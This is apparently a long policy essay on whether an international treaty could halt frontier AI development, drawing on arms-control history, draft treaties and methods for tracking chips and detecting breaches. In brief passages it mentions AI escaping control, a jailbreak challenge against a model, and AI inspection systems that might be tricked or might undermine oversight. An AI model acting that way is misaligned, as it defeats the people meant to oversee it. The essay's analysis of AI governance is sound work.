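The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The five that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The others promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear plants, and in return they could get help with nuclear power. Many also had a powerful ally to protect them, and few wanted their neighbours to have the bomb.

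In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) write that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. They partly credit alliances, but think civilian nuclear aid also helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo the weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have the bomb. India made its first one with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, so sharing civilian technology can backfire.

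Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and still came close to building a bomb before the Gulf War of 1991, hiding much of the work from inspectors and American intelligence. The treaty lets members leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that many states do not accept the withdrawal as valid but could not reverse it.

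### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. President Nixon had already given up the American programme in 1969. His advisers thought that germs were unreliable weapons, that the United States could rely on its nuclear arsenal, and that biological weapons might give poorer states a cheap means of mass killing. The United States lost little by giving them up, and the negotiators included no system of inspections in the convention.

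The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the breach in 1992.

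Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. Without inspections, neither side could correct such a mistake. Negotiators spent years on a system of checks, but the United States rejected it in 2001, saying it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem.

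States put much more work into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they signed in 1993. It bans the weapons completely and requires members to destroy any they have. Chemical weapons had limited value against a modern army because troops with masks and protective suits can survive most gas attacks. But Iraq had recently used them to terrible effect against Iran and its own Kurdish population. Major chemical companies supported the convention and helped design the inspections. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, which inspectors then visit. Factories may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. Members also restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined.

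The Chemical Weapons Convention has been much more successful at removing large arsenals than at preventing small secret ones. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, most of it American and Russian. But inspectors have much more trouble finding undeclared stocks. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces used sarin again in 2017. Members may demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

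### The gases that damaged the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the most successful of these treaties, restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which private companies made for profit for use in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. That year governments signed a convention that committed them to research but set no binding limits on CFCs. Two years later they agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs, and they later agreed to phase them out completely.

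DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed regulation but began to support international limits in 1986. CFCs made up only a small part of its sales, and it expected to sell the replacements. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade in the gases with non-members. Members have now eliminated about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it controls. In 2018 scientists found from air measurements that somebody was again producing one of the banned gases, and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

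The American government had estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, mostly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country took part. In terms of the earlier example of two racing countries, the United States was better off holding back whatever the others did. Negotiators therefore had to persuade other countries to join, but did not have to persuade the leading country to take a risk.

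### Conditions for a successful treaty

These cases suggest six conditions that make a treaty more likely to succeed. The table shows how each case, and frontier AI as of late 2026, scores on them.

| Case | Shared belief in the danger | Low value of what states give up | Detectable breaches | Few key parties | Substitutes or payments | Penalties for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
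| Partial Test Ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Biological weapons | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

The scores are rough, and six cases are too few to show which conditions a treaty needs. The test ban, for example, lasted without penalties for outsiders. But frontier AI has the same scores as the Baruch Plan, which failed.

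**Shared belief in the danger.** Prominent AI researchers and executives in the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war. Finke argues that governments would accept more intrusive controls if they feared AI as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. But negotiators in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and AI has done nothing comparable. The New Indian Express reported that Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" in September 2026.

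**Low value of what states give up.** AI meets this condition less well than any of the others. Investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year because they expect the next, more capable systems to be worth far more than today's, and generals may expect the same. Supporters of a halt can point out that companies and governments would give up only those future systems and keep the AI they already have, which is very useful and which many of them have barely begun to apply.

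**Detectable breaches.** Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which are at least as hard to hide as a battleship under construction. But Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and an inspector who finds a data centre still has to find out what its chips are doing.

An AI treaty would involve fewer key parties than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had to deal with dozens of countries that could have built a bomb. Two countries lead in AI, and a handful of companies make the chips. This advantage may not last. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms could eventually let many more groups build superintelligence with ordinary hardware. If states are going to negotiate, that is a reason to do it early.

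**Substitutes or compensation.** Companies could build specialised systems for medicine or engineering instead of general ones, though these would not replace everything that investors hope to sell. The leading country could also compensate its rival for holding back. Stafford and Trager argue that it should share knowledge rather than promise money, because the promise would be hard to believe. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, since the follower could no longer threaten to catch up. A follower that received knowledge would stay close enough to start racing again if the leader broke its word.

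In the model, when coming first is very valuable, a technology-sharing deal works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. The current American lead of several months might fall within that range, and Chinese companies already take some American knowledge through distillation, so the United States has something they want. But US policy is to keep American technology from China, and an official who expected China to cheat would also see sharing it as helping China win.

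**Penalties for outsiders.** The United States and its allies could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out of a treaty, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with non-members. This would probably work for years against a small country. It would be far less effective against China, which already faces such controls, and nobody could easily impose it on the United States. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, says the United States tends to overlook other states' breaches to keep an agreement alive. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, is more hopeful, arguing that arms control is possible even when relations are tense and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

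### How AI differs from the earlier cases

AI is profitable, privately built and useful in peacetime. So were CFCs, but DuPont could give them up and sell something else to the same customers, while Anthropic and OpenAI have little to sell except AI. A halt would threaten the plans on which they have raised money and ordered compute, so they would have far more reason than DuPont to lobby against a treaty or look for gaps in it.

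AI's peaceful uses are also harder to separate from its dangerous ones. A nuclear power station needs uranium enriched to only a few per cent, while a bomb usually needs about 90%, so inspectors can measure the difference. AI has no such boundary, because the abilities that make a model a better programmer also make it better at hacking and at AI research. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states may want to limit a military technology but do not want to lose its civilian uses. Under a limit on compute, they would lose some of AI's civilian uses along with some of its military ones.

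Finke also points out that the ozone layer thinned slowly, which gave governments time to agree on research first and limits later. Because AI is moving much faster, he suggests setting limits first and keeping them in place while the parties work out when it would be safe to relax them.

The most serious difference from past cases is that leading states may think superintelligence would be decisive. The nuclear powers accepted a Non-Proliferation Treaty that restricted other countries but let them keep their own bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union both promised to give up biological weapons, but the Soviet Union, which valued them more, cheated. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that hostile states generally will not limit what they consider critical to their goals, and a good deal of the history supports this.

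Two treaties come close to being exceptions. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited battleships, which most admirals thought would decide a naval war. The limits held down spending for over a decade, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict defences against long-range missiles. A working defence might have given its owner an enormous advantage, but both sides doubted that they could build one, and each expected the other to respond with more missiles. The United States left that treaty in 2002. So rivals have limited weapons they considered very important, sometimes for decades, when they expected a race to bring neither side a lasting advantage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains an annotated draft treaty, cites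 past agreements as proof that such mechanisms are feasible, but not as proof that they would work for AI.

### A weapon that could destroy its owner

Supporters of a treaty reasonably reply to this history that no state gains from a weapon that destroys its owner. The United States wanted to keep the atomic bomb because Americans could control it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it would not give its builder a decisive advantage, and a state that gave it up would lose nothing of value. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China and the United States both have a vital interest in preventing a race. Officials who accepted this would see AI as much more like CFCs than like the bomb.

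States have built other weapons that could have destroyed them, including hydrogen bombs and the Soviet Union's weaponized smallpox. But they could keep those weapons in storage and hope never to use them, while still frightening their enemies. An uncontrollable superintelligence would be dangerous as soon as somebody built it. If loss of control is very likely, the argument for giving up superintelligence is stronger than the argument for giving up nuclear arms was.

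If it is only fairly likely, the argument is weaker, because officials may think the benefits are worth the risk. The argument also won't persuade those who trust their own engineers to keep control.

Accidents could change governments' minds about AI, as fallout helped to do before the nuclear test ban. But scientists could measure the radioactive strontium in milk and trace it to the tests. After an AI accident that people contain, as they did at Hugging Face, one official may conclude that the technology is too dangerous to build, and another that people can contain the next accident too.

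## What would a treaty to halt AI development contain?

If governments decided that superintelligence was too dangerous to build, they would have to agree on exactly what companies must stop doing. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. They want a halt that lasts until people can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. They call the numbers in their draft best guesses that would need further study.

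### Limits on training and chips

Scher and colleagues propose a ban on new training runs that take more than 10²⁴ calculations, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. A developer planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show its code and data to the treaty's officials, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could use up to 10²³ FLOP to further train models that already existed.

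The upper limit is low. DeepSeek had already used about four times as much computing power to train its R1 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

The treaty would also make countries register every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips and bring them into registered facilities, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, though some small owners would have to move theirs to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as officials could track them, but countries outside the treaty normally couldn't buy any.

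The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, ten weeks to reach 10²³ and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unregistered group of that size would therefore be of little use for training a large new model, but someone could use it to secretly give an existing model more training than the treaty allows. That matters more now than in 2025 because existing models are much better.

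People could still use today's AI, and companies could develop specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars. Some of these could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP with special permission.

The United States and China would run the treaty through a council, and each could veto any decision, including a surprise inspection of its own territory. The council could later admit other countries. A technical body would handle daily business. In an emergency, its director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips, could agree to follow the rules without being a party to the treaty, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

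### Why a limit on compute is not enough

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The amount needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After eight more years at that rate, a training run that now takes 100,000 H100s would take about 15, too few to need registration. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

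Eight years is probably too short an estimate for a world with a treaty, because researchers need a lot of compute to test new methods and a limit on compute would slow their work too. The limit would not stop that work, so Scher and colleagues want to ban research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also ban research on better AI chips and on ways to train large models across many small sites. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research.

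Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible for AI because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A ban would work best against large projects that need many experts. A few people working on a new idea with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

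The draft also lets people run existing models, a gap that has grown since 2025. Scher and colleagues allowed this partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once AI could do a substantial share of AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train it. AI has now begun to speed up its own development, as Amodei warns, so governments that adopted the draft would probably have to restrict the use of existing models for AI research and monitor what people do with them.

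### Two other drafts and a gradual start

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the same upper limit two years earlier. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also proposes the same limit. The three drafts differ more in their other restrictions and in who would make the decisions.

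| | Miotti | Yudkowsky and Soares | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new models | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Supervision starts at | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Use of existing models above the limit | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| General AI research | No ban | Restricted | Restricted |
| Decisions | Yearly conference, with an agency to follow | Council of 15, mostly by majority | United States and China, each with a veto |

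Miotti's ban on using large models would now require withdrawing AI that companies and the public rely on. He would respond to better training methods by lowering the limits over time instead of banning research. That spares researchers at first, but the limits would eventually have to fall low enough to cover ordinary computers.

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's draft, the United States and China could both lose a vote. Smaller countries would have good reason to prefer this, since a superintelligence would threaten them too, but neither great power is likely to accept it.

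Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign the whole treaty at once, so they outline a series of stages. The United States and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems, and would start tracking chips. Next they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The halt would begin only in the fourth stage, and the last two stages cover making superintelligence safe and then building it.

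Yudkowsky and Soares advise against starting with smaller steps because they think the situation is already out of control. A gradual start would give governments practice in checking on each other, but it would also allow time for chips to spread and training methods to improve. Governments could shorten the delay by setting dates for the later stages at the start.

### Agreements short of a halt

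Amodei has discussed four levels of agreement with China, counting the exchange of warnings and information. The other three range from a narrow ban on one use of AI to a full pause.

The narrowest proposal is a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. According to *Silly* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, Amodei hoped in September 2026 that Trump and Xi would agree to one. The blogger calls the idea suicidal and asks how anyone would detect a violation before the weapon was used. That objection is fair if the ban is meant to stop a government's own secret laboratories, since the Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention. But the ban could also commit each government to stopping its companies' models from helping terrorists. Both countries could accept that part without trusting each other, because each would be safer for doing it even if the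 other cheated.

Countries could also exchange warnings without trusting each other much. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Sharing the locations of data centres would be harder, because an enemy could use them to choose targets.

The third level is a limit on the speed of AI progress. A Plebe's Site reports that Amodei thinks this would be "very difficult" to agree on because of AI's military value. The United States could accept a mild limit without much trust, because it is ahead and Chinese companies would have less to copy. But if both countries had to progress at the same speed, China would stay behind, so it would probably want something in return, such as access to chips.

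The fourth level is a full pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei calls an agreement on one "unlikely". In June 2026 he said every relevant company and country would have to take part and others would have to be able to verify it, adding, "I don't trust China at all," 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* reported. A country could not safely accept a pause on trust alone if it believed that a secret project might give its rival a decisive advantage. The exception is a government that fears catastrophe so much that it would stop even if its rival continued.

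### How a halt would end

A halt needs a way to end, or governments that hope to benefit from advanced AI later will be reluctant to join. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for ending it, including a scientific consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, a years-long record of solving such problems, and strong protection against misuse. The United States and China would both have to agree to loosen the limits, so either could keep the halt in force indefinitely.

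A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Either great power seems unlikely to do this, because a government that wanted to leave would probably want to use that hardware.

Finke looked at eight earlier international agreements and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. He assumes that governments would relax an AI treaty by raising the compute limit in steps, and he grades several possible conditions for doing so. The table gives his grades on the three criteria he considers most important.

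| Condition | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify | Preserves national sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the parties must all consent | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Extraordinary events that let a country withdraw | Low | Low | High |
| No AI accidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparation | High | Medium | Medium |

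Progress in safety reflects the danger best, but somebody has to judge it. Governments could ask a council of experts whether ending the halt would make a catastrophe more likely. The governments might disagree with the council's answer, perhaps because they worried more about unemployment or less about extinction. They could instead give the council specific tests, but a system can pass a test without being safe. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody got it to answer all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

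Finke therefore recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The governments would have to approve these conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the governments couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

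Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to race could refuse to extend the treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft would instead let a government that wanted to keep the halt refuse to lift it. The fixed end date in Finke's plan also gives companies time to prepare for a burst of development, so governments would need to control the growth of computing capacity during the halt.

Critics may also ask whether researchers could learn enough about safety without building more advanced systems. Amodei says this concern was a good reason not to pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His view supports a halt now better than it supports one lasting decades, since results from today's models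 might not hold for a superintelligence. Researchers might have to test their methods on slightly stronger systems, which is a reason to raise the limit in small steps.

### Objections to a halt

Superintelligence does not exist yet, but governments have banned weapons in advance before. A 1995 protocol banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them in war. Superintelligence would be harder to identify than such a laser. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and because nobody could safely test for that, they would ban large training runs instead. Such a ban would also stop some harmless systems and might miss a dangerous one. Finke mentions limits based on abilities, such as a model being able to copy itself without help. These would target the danger more directly, but developers could be sure that a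 model had such an ability only after they had built it.

A more serious objection is that a halt would sacrifice some of AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Scher and colleagues would allow specialised medical AI, which might deliver some of those cures, but they accept that the world would lose other benefits and that industry and financial markets would suffer. If the American government took control of private chips, it might also have to compensate their owners.

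How long a delay a halt could justify depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths. If a halt reduced the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, it would save, on average, 400 million of the eight billion people now alive, as many as AI would save in 20 years. If it reduced the chance only from 1% to 0.5%, it would save as many as AI would in two years. This comparison understates the case for a halt because it ignores the loss of future generations in an extinction and assumes that AI would start saving lives immediately.

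Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, in which case a long halt would achieve little. He also expects AI to help defend against its careless or malicious use. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the hardest safety problems, and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with them. They think relying on AI to make AI safe might work, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

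A halt would also give governments more power over computing and research. They would keep lists of chips, monitor their use, track researchers and punish those who published forbidden results. A similar American rule treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and courts have never settled whether that violates free speech. Scher and colleagues answer that a race could be worse, because the people who controlled a superintelligence, perhaps only one to ten of them, might gain unrivalled power. They suggest narrow powers, openness and international oversight as safeguards. Their answer is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, people would live under the controls for a long time and gain much less from them.

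American critics' objection that a halt would surrender their country's lead is only partly true, though Scher and colleagues concede it. The United States would lose the chance to build better models than China, but it would keep the better models it already had. Chinese companies could not legally train new models of the same size, and the ban on research would make it harder for them to catch up by other means. If both sides obeyed, a halt could preserve much of the present American lead, which might make it less attractive to Beijing than to Washington. The United States would be in real danger of losing its lead if China cheated and nobody noticed in time.

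## Could a breach of the treaty be detected and stopped?

With today's methods, governments could probably find a secret project that used several hundred thousand AI chips. A small project would be much harder to find, and researchers quietly improving AI training methods would be harder still. A treaty can still work despite some undetected cheating, as long as the other parties can find the cheating and respond before the cheater builds something dangerous. For now, they have that time because building dangerous AI takes huge numbers of chips, but they will have less of it as training methods improve.

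### Why chips are the main handle

AI developers need data, training methods and chips. Data and methods are easy to copy and hide, but chips are expensive objects that inspectors can count. The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for checking on developers, partly because they can't build frontier AI without it.

Very few companies can make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make nearly all of that memory. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, and in the worst case governments could stop production.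 Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. But China has its own factories and would have to let inspectors into them.

Large groups of chips also use a lot of electricity. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Satellite images can show the power lines that usually supply a site of that size. This check will weaken, because each year's chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's.

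### Finding the chips

Inspectors could start with existing production and sales records. Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a closer search to leave about a million unaccounted for.

Governments could track chips better than outside researchers because they can demand sellers' confidential records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the United States and China together could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Plan A is the group's proposal for the two countries to control AI development jointly, and the blog's author helped write it, so his account is not independent. The estimate also seems optimistic, since Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about 3% of the world's total, had been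 smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Owners would also have to declare their chips, which requires a law but no new technology. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, officials would begin monitoring every site with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day. They would reach sites with more than 1,000 by the tenth day and those with more than 100 by the hundredth. Finding the smallest groups of chips covered by the treaty could take two years. Governments could encourage small owners to register by offering to buy chips or subsidise electricity at registered sites.

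Satellites can help find large undeclared data centres. One automated system for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a data centre that a government tried to hide would be harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

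Inspectors could visit suspicious places, including factories with unusually high power use. They would need no new equipment, because a data centre is unmistakable from the inside. The difficulty is political, because a government may fear what else the inspectors will see.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A registered data centre might be used to answer customers' questions or to secretly train a new model. Inspectors can already rule out training by switching the chips off and checking that they stay off, but then nobody can use them.

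Researchers are developing ways to check for breaches while letting permitted work continue. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared job to see whether they got the same result, or measure a data centre's activity from outside the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter could detect training hidden in work the operator had declared as ordinary use. With the best disguise the researchers found, about one run in seven escaped detection after a day of monitoring, but the training needed 93% more compute to get the same result. This is encouraging, though a government would have far more money and time to devise a disguise.

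Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks technology for monitoring data centres could be ready in one to two years. He has recommended grants to organisations building it, which gives him some grounds for optimism but may also bias him towards it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) predicts that research done now will make future agreements easier by making checks cost less and expose fewer secrets.

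### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Governments already use spies, intercepted messages and informants to look for secret weapons programmes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates intelligence from human sources as highly feasible and ready in under a year. A large secret data centre would need builders, engineers, suppliers and AI researchers, any of whom might reveal it.

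Governments could give insiders reasons to report a breach. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for an informant's family. But governments can't rely on informants coming forward in time. The scientist who exposed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme defected 17 years after the Soviet Union had signed the ban, a delay that would be far too long for AI.

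### Checking on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by a co-author of the draft treaty, lists 28 methods governments could use to enforce the treaty's ban on AI research. It does not settle exactly which research the ban should cover.

Many useful experiments need little equipment. Scher cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. That is half the amount that owners would have to register under the draft treaty. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a bigger cluster, which would be easier to find.

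Inspectors could review the code for any training on registered chips. If they found an important new method that nobody had published, they would have evidence of forbidden research. A secret team could still invent such a method, but could not use it on the world's largest computers without risking detection.

Governments could watch the existing AI companies more directly by stationing auditors there full time, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Companies might also have to register research plans in advance, submit results before publication and have several employees sign statements that no banned work was going on. AI systems could read the companies' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets better than human readers would. But someone would have to make sure that nobody had tricked the AI systems and that the systems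 themselves were not undermining the inspection.

Scher has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for finding secret projects. Investigators could also interview researchers, or search homes and computers with a warrant from an international judge whom the host country had accepted. He also lists lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening.

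Governments could quickly start using interviews, informants and signed statements. Scher thinks several other methods, especially those for monitoring chip use, still need a lot of development.

Many of these methods would be intrusive. Researchers might have to accept monitoring software on their work computers, or work in secure rooms without their phones. Scher warns that officials could misuse such powers to persecute opponents, suppress legitimate research or steal secrets. Whistleblower programmes carry less of this risk, which is another reason to rely on them first.

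Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, even with all 28 methods. A hidden site could run both experiments and AI systems that do the research themselves. Such systems are easy to copy, and unlike human researchers they have no colleagues or relatives who might report them. AI already speeds up research at the leading companies, so a shortage of skilled people limits a secret project less than it once did. Governments could ban models that are good at AI research, but no test can yet reliably establish the most a model can do.

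A law would still discourage most people. Scher guesses that researchers would put 1–10% as much effort into frontier AI as before, though he calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, improvements that now take one year would take at least ten. Progress might slow much less if AI systems did most of the research.

### How long a breach would take

The time needed for a forbidden training run depends on how many chips a cheater can hide and how good the training methods are. The draft treaty's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, while Aguirre would set it a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷. In the table, the times for 10²⁴ FLOP come from Scher and his co-authors. The other columns scale up their figures, and the last two assume that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year.

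| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Equally capable model, two years later | Equally capable model, four years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | 13 days | 1.4 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years | 4 months | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | 3.6 years | 5 months |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | 36 years | 4 years |

A cheat with 10,000 hidden H100 chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit on training compute in little more than a day, before inspectors were likely to notice. But the limit is deliberately cautious, and models better than those it would allow already exist. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same cheat more than three years, long enough for an informant to come forward or a satellite to spot the site. After four more years of research progress at the present rate, two weeks would be enough to get the same result, so the research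 ban matters as much as the chip count.

These times cover only the final training run. The AI Futures Project expects 1.5% of chips to stay hidden, which would be about 300,000 chips today. If each were as powerful as an H100, they could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under six weeks. Yet the group thinks a secret project with that share of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, Astral Codex Ten reports. The time a real project would need for experiments and mistakes helps to explain the difference. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group admits "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and says that many of its members had different intuitions.

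Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how the time available to catch a breach could shrink even if nobody cheated at first. He models two countries that pause while the compute available to them keeps doubling every six months. At the start, a follower six months behind the leader would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waited two years to start, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have many more chips.

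With a shorter warning time, the countries must spend more on monitoring to deter each other. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes more expensive than the agreement is worth to them after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Under Gan's assumptions, Plan A's five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring or other help to last.

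Gan's figures are illustrative, and some come from an AI Futures Project scenario. But they point to a weakness in the draft treaty, which lets factories keep making AI chips. A limit on new chips would give the parties more time to respond to cheating.

A government could also break the treaty openly, using chips that inspectors already knew about. With a million registered H100s, it could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days. Scher and his co-authors accept that leaving the chips in place makes it faster to break the treaty this way. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but people would lose the use of today's AI.

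Less drastic precautions are possible. Each great power could have a switch that permanently disabled the other's registered chips. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep running, or governments could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them after a breach. The draft mentions these options but does not require them. A country might reasonably hesitate to give a rival a switch that could shut down much of its own economy.

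### Sanctions and chip cut-offs

Under the draft treaty, the other parties would respond to a breach with diplomacy and economic sanctions before trying anything more forceful. Heavier penalties can make up for weaker monitoring. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring had to catch 44% of unfinished cheating to deter a state with a 10% chance of success in each period. If penalties doubled what the state stood to lose, monitoring would need to catch only 17%.

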